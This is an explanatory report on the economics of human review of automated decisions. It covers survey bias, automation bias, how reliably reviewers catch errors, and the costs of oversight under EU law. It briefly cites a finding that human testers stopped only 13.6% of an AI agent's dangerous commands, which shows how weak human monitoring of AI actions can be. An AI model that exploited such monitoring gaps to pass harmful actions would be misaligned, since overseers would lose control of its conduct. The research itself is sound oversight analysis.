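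The last possibility is serious because saying they would pay for the human, unlike the rest of the service, makes respondents look good. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the bias in the effect of a single feature cannot be inferred from the average bias in an experiment. In its re-analysis of three experiments, the two biases sometimes had opposite signs. To measure how much people overstate the human premium, a researcher would have to sell the service with and without a human, and ask a separate group what they would pay for each version.

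### Remedies

Researchers have three common ways to reduce the bias. They can warn respondents about it beforehand, a method economists call cheap talk, often with a reminder that money spent on one thing isn't available for another. They can ask respondents afterwards how certain they are, and count a yes only if the respondent is confident. Or they can give the answers consequences, for example by carrying out one randomly selected choice and charging for it.

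Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's analysis, cheap talk reduced the gap by 41%, certainty questions by 99%, and telling people that their answers would matter by 95%. In nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues examined, results were reported with and without a correction, and the median ratio fell from 2.66 to 1.18 with one. But these studies started with an unusually large bias, so there was more to remove.

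The evidence for cheap talk in choice experiments is weaker. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, examined 12 articles that tested it. Three found that it worked, four had mixed results and five found that it didn't. The three positive articles showed only that people stated lower amounts after the warning. None compared those amounts with real payments, so a warning could lower them too far and still appear to work. Some of the articles that found it didn't work may have had no bias for the warning to remove. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual hypothetical bias*, found that cheap talk works better when the actual bias is larger, when the good is public, and when the script includes a budget reminder.

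The 99% figure for certainty questions also needs some caution. Suppose 50 of 100 respondents say they would pay for human review, then rate their certainty from 1 to 10. If 20 of them answer 10 and another 12 answer 8 or 9, the researcher can report 20 buyers with a cutoff of 10 or 32 with a cutoff of 8. Researchers who have real payments for comparison can find the cutoff that fits best. A survey about human parole boards has no such payments, so nobody can tell which cutoff is right. Haghani and colleagues also cite work in which the wrong correction made the bias worse.

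The most convincing way to make survey answers better predict payment is to give them real consequences. A researcher can't do this with bail decisions, but a tax company could tell respondents that one in 50 of them will receive the option they chose, at the stated price. Respondents would then have a reason to take every choice seriously, and the company would have to deliver only a few human reviews.

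### What a stated price of $60 might mean

Suppose a survey finds that people would pay an average of $60 for a human to review an automated decision. Dividing $60 by the published ratios gives the following estimates of what they would actually pay.

| Ratio used | Stated ÷ real payment | Real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, average for consumer goods | 1.21 | $50 |
| Murphy and colleagues, median | 1.35 | $44 |
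| Penn and Hu, average as reported by Crane | about 2 | $30 |
| Murphy and colleagues, mean | 2.60 | $23 |
| List and Gallet, average | about 3 | $20 |

The real figure could therefore be from $20 to $50. The upper part of that range seems more likely for a private service such as a tax review, because Schmidt and Bijmolt's studies cover the most similar purchases, and the lower part seems more likely for a public safeguard such as a human judge. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that choice experiments and similar methods overstate what people will pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions do, which would lower the $50 slightly.

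Murphy and colleagues found that the ratio of stated to real payment rises with the stated amount. Their simplest equation gives a ratio of about 3 for a stated $60, or a real payment of about $20. Their data are more than 20 years old, and if $60 today is worth about $30 in the money of those studies, the ratio is about 2.7 and the real payment about $23.

Applying the same range of ratios to the highest price in the Hong Kong survey of patients, $158 for a human clinician instead of AI, would reduce it to between $53 and $130. Even $53 would be a substantial premium, so hypothetical bias gives little reason to conclude that people would pay nothing, though it is a good reason to distrust the exact prices.

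### The privacy comparison

Online privacy is probably the closest parallel to human oversight. Most people say they care about privacy, few can check whether a company protects it, and it usually comes up while they are trying to do something else.

In 2014 a student project offered every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 in bitcoin. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker used the sign-up process to study privacy. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and promised some students a free pizza in return. Students promised pizza were much less likely to protect their friends by entering false addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy. The students also had to choose among digital wallets that differed in who could see their transactions. Whatever they had said about privacy, many picked a wallet near the top of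 the list, although they could have found one that suited them better by looking slightly longer.

How much people value privacy depends heavily on whether they start with it, so the results above may not show that they value it little. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein found this in 2013 when they gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and then let them swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, giving up $2 for privacy, while only 10% of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. Both groups chose between the same two cards, so there is no reason to treat one figure rather than the other as the true share of people who think privacy is worth $2.

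Some researchers reply that people give data away because they are badly informed or see no point in resisting. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans, Joseph Turow and colleagues found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. Someone who believes that companies already have her data would see refusing a discount to protect it as a waste of money. The legal scholar Daniel Solove adds that a person who trades an email address for a pizza has judged only the risk of that one disclosure, so the trade reveals little about how much she values privacy in general.

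Better information does change what people buy, though not by much. In an experiment published in 2011, Janice Tsai and colleagues had people shop online for real products and showed some of them simple privacy ratings next to the search results. Those people tended to choose shops with better ratings and paid about 60 cents more on purchases of around $15. Lack of information had therefore hidden a modest preference for privacy. The experiment doesn't show how much people would pay if they also believed they could still protect their privacy.

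Doubt that paying will make a difference may matter even more for human oversight. A customer who suspects that the reviewer will click "approve" without reading has good reason not to pay. She is refusing nominal oversight, and might still pay well for a reviewer with the time and authority to change the decision.

### Defaults, effort and timing

A starting point can matter just as much when the stakes are far higher than the $2 in the gift card example. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Under the new rule 86% took part, compared with 49% of employees hired shortly before it, who had to sign up themselves. Both groups could join or leave whenever they liked, and people hired a year apart are unlikely to have had such different views about saving.

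Small amounts of effort have a similar effect. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested designs for the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. Moving the "reject" button from the first page to a later one raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Only 40 people took part, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a few extra clicks were evidently enough to make many people accept tracking they would otherwise have rejected.

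Timing also affects what people pay. Serge Egelman and colleagues found in 2009 that shoppers paid more for privacy when they saw privacy ratings before choosing a shop than when they saw them after clicking through to one. By then they had nearly finished, and going back meant restarting the search. A bank would probably sell more human reviews if it first mentioned them at the start of a loan application rather than on the last page.

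Together, these effects can make the same preferences produce very different sales. Suppose a service has 1,000 customers, and 600 of them (60%) value human review at more than its price of $10. If the option is in a menu that only a quarter of customers open, 150 of the 600 see it. If a third of those doubt that the review is genuine, 100 buy it, and take-up is 10%. If the company instead includes the review by default and lets customers remove it to save $10, all 600 might keep it. If half of the other 400 never get round to removing it, take-up is 80%.

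Sales figures therefore don't prove how much people care about human oversight. In the most informative test, customers would read what the reviewer does and how often the reviewer changes a decision, then have to choose whether to buy a review, with neither option preselected. If most of them still turned down a $5 review they could easily afford, the website's design would be an unlikely explanation.

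## Whether the human who is paid for catches errors

Customers who doubt that a paid reviewer will improve anything may be right. A reviewer makes an automated system more accurate only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who reverses 50 decisions, 40 of which were wrong, leaves 70 errors (100 − 40 + 10). A reviewer who reverses 50 at random will typically correct 5 errors and introduce 45, which leaves 140. Both reverse 5% of decisions, so a customer can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether a reviewer improves accuracy.

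### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. The article covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials can disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can comply with the first group by having someone approve every decision without reading it.

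Reviewers who try to catch errors often rely on the system instead of checking other evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

Other reviewers override the system in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often detained defendants whom a risk-assessment tool had recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

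Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, which makes the staff poorly placed to correct it. Suppose the algorithm is right 90% of the time, an official working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the official will be right in only 8 of them. An official who always overrides the algorithm when they disagree lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the algorithm, the official has to tell those 8 cases from the other 18.

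The usual remedies don't seem to help much. In the experiments Green reviews, explanations of an algorithm's reasoning often made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

Green also objects that a human check makes a bad algorithm look safe and gives its owners someone to blame. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, despite having admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. People who pay for a human so they can hold somebody responsible may get a scapegoat with little power over the system.

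### Newer tests

Most of Green's evidence predates 2021 and concerns risk scores, forecasts and older kinds of automation. Later experiments also find that people miss many errors, but how many they miss depends heavily on the type of error.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a company's emissions.

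A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. It may have been too small, or people may already have been trying and found the harder errors too difficult. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they let fewer errors through. Half of the participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong. They flagged fewer errors than the rest but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

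Errors were much more common in this experiment than in most real work. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In contrast, Anthropic's testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, saw a single bad prompt among many harmless ones.

An AI's errors can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI gave them a wrong answer. But there is little evidence from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

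### When people catch a faulty score

Green acknowledges one real workplace where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault then fed the tool wrong information about some families, often a zero in place of the recorded value. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

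Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This was true even for reports the tool had put in the highest-risk group, which a worker could dismiss only with a supervisor's approval.

The workers had information the tool lacked, which probably explains much of their success. They had taken the call and could look up the family's records themselves. They also had the authority to disagree. Someone who sees only the score and the data behind it is much less likely to know when to overrule it.

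The fault may also have been easier to spot than most. A worker can notice that a score leaves out a parent's criminal record, but probably not that the tool has learned to give too much weight to poverty. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so workers faced few large errors. The recalculated score is only a prediction, so the study can't show whether the workers' decisions kept children safer.

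Working conditions also affect how well reviewers catch errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely too much on software, while being accountable for their decisions makes them rely on it less. Green suggests having reviewers reach their own view before they see the algorithm's, which has helped in some experiments. But the German bankers who assessed loans this way still gave advice no more accurate than the AI's.

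Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task they are supposed to check. A company that pays for expert review today may therefore also have to pay for training to get the same quality in ten years.

### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or an unfair AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one that was not, according to the Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

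In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well as an employee or a borrower. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

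That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much the applicant had repaid. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals paid little attention to either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, though this may overstate the software's accuracy, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

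Although the unfair, generic AI had only a weak influence on each decision, it still changed who was chosen overall. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI reversed it, so that men were favoured. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

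The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, as much with an AI as without one. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. An Italian who paid to have a German banker check an automated loan decision might therefore be adding the banker's bias to the system's.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained about never learning whether their decisions had been right, and without that feedback a reviewer can repeat the same mistake for years.

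### How a careless reviewer can undercut a careful one

Some reviewers may be good, but customers have to be able to tell which ones. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and she can buy a human review from one of several companies. A careful reviewer spends 30 minutes on her file, which costs the company $30, while a careless one spends two minutes, which costs $2. Both send her a letter confirming the refusal, with a reviewer's name at the bottom.

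The review is a credence good because the applicant can't judge its quality even after receiving the result. She can't tell from the letter how long the reviewer spent or whether they missed an error, and a mistaken refusal that the reviewer failed to catch looks the same to her as a correct one.

The careful company has to charge at least $30. The careless one can charge the same and keep $28, or charge $20 and take its rival's customers. Suppose a careful review is worth $50 to the customer and a careless one nothing. If she thinks half the companies are careful, she will pay at most $25, which doesn't cover the cost of a careful review. Careful companies can stay in business only if customers believe at least 60% of companies are careful. If some of them give up, customers have reason to offer even less.

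Reviewers sometimes spend almost no time on a decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Patients had no way to find out for themselves how long a doctor had spent on their request.

Experiments show a similar problem with other expert services. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), a customer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves both, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Solving the problem is worth 10 points to the customer. If experts can charge for the expensive treatment and provide the cheap one, a visit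 is worth only 5 points on average. In theory, competition then pushes the price down to 3, too low to cover the expensive treatment, so big problems go unsolved. Four experts and four customers together earn 12 points, compared with 24 if experts treated everyone honestly.

Real participants did better than this, because some experts were honest and many customers trusted them. Making experts liable, so that they had to solve the problem, reduced the remaining losses. Letting customers see which treatment they got didn't help, although in theory it should have removed those losses.

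Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. Many told it to maximise the joint earnings of expert and customer. When customers could see the goal, they chose these experts in large numbers, and the market did better than one with only humans. The gain disappeared when the goal was hidden. Customers can read an AI's instructions but not a human reviewer's intentions, so honest human reviewers could be at a disadvantage. In a real market, though, customers would also need proof that the instructions a company disclosed were the real ones. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer ones may behave differently.

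### What reputation did

Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, tested whether customers learn which experts are good by going back to them. The 300 online participants were in groups of three experts and three customers. Skilled experts diagnosed a problem correctly 75% of the time and less skilled experts 50%. Customers couldn't see how skilled an expert was, but they could recognise each expert from round to round and saw their own earnings from each visit. After ten rounds, skilled experts still attracted no more customers than the others.

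Experts could then rent an algorithmic aid that raised their accuracy to as much as 90%. Customers paid the fee and could see who had rented the aid. Less skilled experts rented it 73% of the time and skilled experts only 45%. When Erlei and Meub instead offered experts a way to improve their own skill, both groups bought it equally often. Skilled experts seem to have refused the aid to show that they didn't need it.

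A second experiment supports this explanation. When experts had only one round left and so no reputation to build, skilled and unskilled experts rented the aid about equally often. In these experiments, customers lost little when a skilled expert refused the aid, because its fee roughly cancelled the benefit of extra accuracy. They would have lost more if the aid had been cheaper. A reviewer who advertises working without AI may likewise be giving up accuracy to look competent.

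Reputation works better when customers eventually notice bad service. Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved the service customers received. But a customer whose reviewer missed an error may never find out, so her rating may reflect only what she saw, such as the slow replies and dismissive agents that Meta's subscribers complained about.

### Ways to tell a good reviewer from a bad one

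Companies could publish how often their reviewers reverse a decision. The EU already requires online platforms to report a similar figure, the number of decisions they reversed after complaints. A reversal rate can reveal that a reviewer never changes anything, but it can't distinguish between the two reviewers at the start of this section, who both reversed 5%. Publishing it can also encourage reviewers to reverse decisions unnecessarily. British and EU data-protection guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the software too often, and Green objects that this rewards disagreement whether or not it is justified. An independent expert could check a random sample of decisions, including ones the reviewer left alone, to find out how many reversals were right and how many errors remained.

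Planting errors tests a reviewer's ability more directly. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. In Britain's breast-screening programme, radiologists read sets of mammograms for which the right answer is known. The scores help employers monitor staff, but passengers and patients don't use them to choose a screener or radiologist.

A company selling human review could run the same kind of test and publish the results. Twenty planted errors would distinguish a very good reviewer from a mediocre one, since someone who catches half of all errors has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching 18 or more. But the company shouldn't choose the errors itself, because scores depend on the type of error. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues would score very well on a test full of typing mistakes and poorly on one about the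 rules. The test should also include correct decisions, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

Minimum review times are easier to enforce. American laboratories already limit each person to 100 cervical smear slides a day, examined over at least eight hours, which works out at nearly five minutes per slide. A similar rule would stop two-second reviews, but a reviewer could still spend five minutes without paying attention. Beck and colleagues found that time spent was barely related to accuracy in a simple comparison, but slower participants were more accurate after adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other differences.

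Liability gives the company a reason to care about quality even if customers can't judge it. Liability worked in Erlei's experiments, where the rules forced experts to solve the problem. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to discover and prove the missed error. Suppose a careful review costs $28 more than a careless one, one file in 20 contains an error that only a careful review would catch, and a quarter of missed errors are discovered. The company then saves money by being careless unless it has to pay more than $2,240 for each discovered error ($28 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 0.25). TurboTax's guarantee for its experts' mistakes covers penalties and interest, which will often be much less.

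People usually can't choose who reviews a public agency's decision about them, so better information alone won't protect them. Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to publish the evidence for public review and approval. This would need an agreed test. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gaube and colleagues point out that it is still hard to turn such requirements into criteria an inspector could check.

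## Who could pay for human review

Someone also has to pay for the human oversight that the AI Act requires. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a company using a high-risk AI system, for example to screen job applicants, would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. That would pay for roughly 170 hours of work a year, or about a tenth of a full-time job.

This is enough time to watch how a system behaves, but not to review many of its decisions. A lender with 12,000 applications a year would have 51 seconds for each. If each review took half an hour, its staff could review only 340 applications a year. The Commission based its estimate on an average system at an average company, which does not describe a busy lender.

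The supporting study estimated that meeting all the Act's requirements would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance. Human oversight accounts for just over a quarter of that cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, applied the 17% to all spending on AI and concluded that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that worked on the study, called this incorrect, partly because it ignored what companies would have spent anyway. The Commission expected the main duties to apply to only 5% to 15% of AI systems.

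The two sides also disagreed about which costs to count. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the think tank's analyst Ben Mueller included a quality management system, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

The Commission's total for high-risk systems, €100 million to €500 million, covers only suppliers' costs and leaves out what the companies using the systems would spend each year on oversight. According to an evidence report for the UK government, the supporting study also didn't include an estimate of how much of the cost companies would pass on to consumers.

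Newer prices for reviewing a single case are much higher than the cost of a few minutes of staff time. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that rules on disputes with social-media platforms, announced in 2024 that it would charge the platform €95 per case. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which investigates complaints against banks and insurers, charged firms £650 per case in 2025–26. These fees pay for an outsider to investigate a dispute, so a routine check by the company's own staff should cost far less.

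### What it costs to correct one error

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A human review takes 15 minutes and costs $12, at $48 an hour. Reviewers catch half of the errors in the decisions they review. The table compares four ways of using them.

| Who gets a review | Reviews | Total cost | Errors corrected | Errors left | Cost per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
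| Everyone | 1,000 | $12,000 | 10 | 10 | $1,200 |
| Everyone, but reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors | 1,000 | $12,000 | 2.7 | 17.3 | about $4,400 |
| The 20% who pay for one | 200 | $2,400 | 2 | 18 | $1,200 |
| People who ask: half of those with a wrong decision and 4% of the rest | 49 | $588 | 5 | 15 | about $118 |

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, each corrected error costs almost four times as much, although the company's total bill is the same.

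Selling the review doesn't make it more efficient if errors are spread evenly, because buyers are no more likely than anyone else to have a wrong decision. Review on request is far cheaper per corrected error, but only because people with a wrong decision are more likely to ask. If everyone were equally likely to ask, the cost per corrected error would go back to $1,200. Someone who knows her own income can tell when a lender has got it wrong, but a job applicant who never learns why the software rejected her can't tell whether it made a mistake.

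### Why individual purchases fall short

In the example, one review in 100 corrects an error, so a customer has reason to pay $12 only if a correction would be worth at least $1,200 to her. She has no reason to count the benefit her review might have for other people, which can be large.

In October 2005, scanners misread thousands of answer sheets from the SAT, an American university entrance test, apparently because damp had made the paper swell. The College Board, which runs the test, learned of the problem after two students requested hand scoring, a service it charged for. More than 4,000 students had received scores that were too low, The New York Times reported in 2006, so the two requests benefited thousands of others as well.

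If everyone waits for somebody else to pay for a check like this, the fault may go unnoticed for years. But a company could find it by reviewing a random sample of decisions. Suppose ten of the 20 errors come from the same fault, and the system makes another 1,000 decisions every month. Reviewing 100 random files a month would cost $1,200 and give the company about a 40% chance of catching an error from that fault in the first month, and about 95% within six months.

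Finding a fault helps other people only if somebody then has to fix it. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, so people who had worked for only part of the year often appeared to owe money. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that this did not prove a debt. A royal commission later described how the government didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, and the scheme continued. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a court case that a publicly funded legal service brought for one woman. The following year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

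The people most often harmed may also be the least able to pay. Green notes that many algorithms used by governments have been biased against people on low incomes, women and minorities. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, cites the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal as a warning about automated welfare decisions. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials checked the families the authority's software flagged, but received no information about why a family had a high risk score. These families needed better-informed reviewers, and the repayments left them less able to pay for one.

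When errors are concentrated among poorer people, optional review corrects fewer of them. Suppose 5% of the poorer half of customers and 35% of the richer half buy a review, and 15 of the 20 errors affect the poorer half. Overall, 20% of customers still buy a review, but the reviewers correct 1.25 errors instead of 2.

### Free review on request

EU data-protection law already entitles people to a free human review of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly agrees or if a law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The company may charge only if a request is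 clearly unfounded or excessive.

Token human involvement may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber over the deactivation of several drivers' accounts because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had to go to court to establish that, and a court case costs far more than a review.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the changes would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that by March 2026 a first compromise draft among the member states had dropped the weakening of Article 22.

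A May 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, kept part of the idea. It describes Article 22 as a right but also states that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then let software decide every loan and pay for human review only when an applicant asked for it.

None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to agree one in February.

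Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the rules in force since 5 February 2026 as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies can automate more decisions, but they must tell the people affected and let them contest a decision and obtain human intervention.

Companies don't have to publish how many people use these rights. American health insurers do report appeals, which are also free, and the health-policy organisation KFF analysed the 2023 figures. People insured through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older people, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

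Humans made many of the original decisions, so these figures don't show how many people want a person instead of software. People also tend to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 81.7% can't be applied to the refusals nobody challenged. But many of those were probably wrong too, since a KFF survey from the same year found that most insured adults didn't know they had a right to appeal.

Removing the fee is therefore not enough to make review widely used. In the worked example, 20 people received a wrong decision. If 11.7% of them asked for a review, even a perfect reviewer could correct only about two errors, the same number that the optional $12 review corrected. A company could raise that number cheaply by putting a button for requesting a review in the refusal letter.

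The AI Act's oversight duty applies to the system rather than to each person's case. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations using them must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could comply by having staff monitor its hiring software, without reconsidering any individual rejection. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

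Companies now have more time to prepare. The European Commission originally expected most of the rules for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council approved an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026. The amendment postpones the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

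### Ways of paying

Optional fees are the easiest to introduce, because a company needs nobody's permission to charge them. RadNet, Intuit and Meta all charge them. As with Meta's subscriptions, people who can't pay don't get a review, and the company can profit from its own mistakes. English exam boards avoid the second problem by not charging for a review of marking if the grade changes.

A law can instead add the cost of review to everyone's price, as the rule requiring two pilots does. The second pilot accounts for at most about $15 of an average return fare, and passengers don't have to decide whether to pay for one. But a law can more easily require someone to be present than to be attentive. Such a law also takes away the cheaper option from customers who would have preferred it.

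Checking a sample costs less than checking every decision. American laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that looked normal the first time. A company that checked one decision in ten, at $12 per check, would add an average of $1.20 to the cost of each decision. The people whose cases it didn't check would benefit only if the sample revealed a fault that affected them too.

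Another way to fund review is to charge the company for each appeal. The Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers. After three free cases a year, the bank or insurer pays £650 per case, whether it wins or loses. Banks and insurers complained that this encouraged claims companies to submit weak cases in bulk, and since April 2025 claims companies have also had to pay a fee.

A charge like this gives companies some reason to avoid mistakes, but perhaps not enough to check every decision. In the worked example, reviewing all 1,000 decisions in advance costs $12,000 and corrects ten errors. If half of the people affected would have appealed, the company avoids five appeals, so it saves money only if each appeal would have cost it more than $2,400. Fixing a fault that causes ten errors every month would pay for itself much sooner than reviewing every decision.

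A levy charges every company in an industry, including those nobody complains about. The ombudsman collects a levy as well as case fees. A levy could pay independent experts to check random samples of decisions, so companies wouldn't choose their own inspectors. But careful companies would pay for checks that careless ones need more, unless the levy rose with the number of errors found.

Insurers would charge careless companies higher premiums if they could measure carelessness. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the company Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer that has to pay for mistakes has reason to test both the software and its human reviewers before setting a premium. But these policies protect the company using the AI, and a person who was wrongly refused a loan still has to discover the error and complain.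 Faults that affect thousands of people at once are also hard to insure, and some large insurers have tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Governments already fund tribunals and legal aid, which let one woman challenge Robodebt without hiring a lawyer. Public funding best suits decisions by public agencies, because the state is responsible for both the agency's mistakes and the reviewers. If the state also paid to review a private lender's mistakes, taxpayers would be covering part of the lender's costs. Public review can also slow down when the number of appeals grows faster than the budget.

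The public money planned for enforcing the AI Act would not pay for many individual reviews. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that supervising the Act would take 1 to 25 full-time staff per member state, plus five at EU level. At most, that is 680 people for the whole EU. They could check whether companies' oversight works, but could not hear every complaint.

### The case against compulsory review

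If the law required a review of every decision in the worked example, all 1,000 customers would pay for it, including the 980 whose cases the system had decided correctly. The $12 charge would hardly matter on a mortgage, but it would add 60% to the price of a $20 service, and some customers might then go without the service.

A fixed cost is hardest on small companies. If oversight costs €8,000 a year, a company that makes 100,000 automated decisions pays 8 cents for each, while one that makes 100 pays €80. Smaller companies may respond by not using AI. According to Tech Monitor, the Center for Data Innovation predicted that the AI Act would reduce European investment in AI by 20%, or €10.9 billion. The Commission replied that the think tank had overestimated how many systems the strict rules would cover. The forecast also covered the whole Act, so we can't tell from it how much investment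 human oversight alone would deter.

Review also takes time. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 250 hours, and people may have to wait for a loan or a benefit payment that the software was right to approve. Reviewing only refusals would spare everyone the software approves that wait. If the system refuses 200 people and 15 of its 20 errors are among them, reviewing the refusals costs $2,400 and corrects 7.5 errors, at $320 each. The other five errors are mistaken approvals, which matter little to the applicants but could be serious if the system were licensing drivers.

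The strongest objection is that reviewers can make an accurate system worse. In the worked example, they never reverse a correct decision. If they reversed just 1% of the 980 correct ones, they would add about ten errors, as many as they corrected, and the company would have spent $12,000 without improving accuracy. If they caught only 13.6% of the errors, reversing more than about three in 1,000 correct decisions would leave customers worse off on average.

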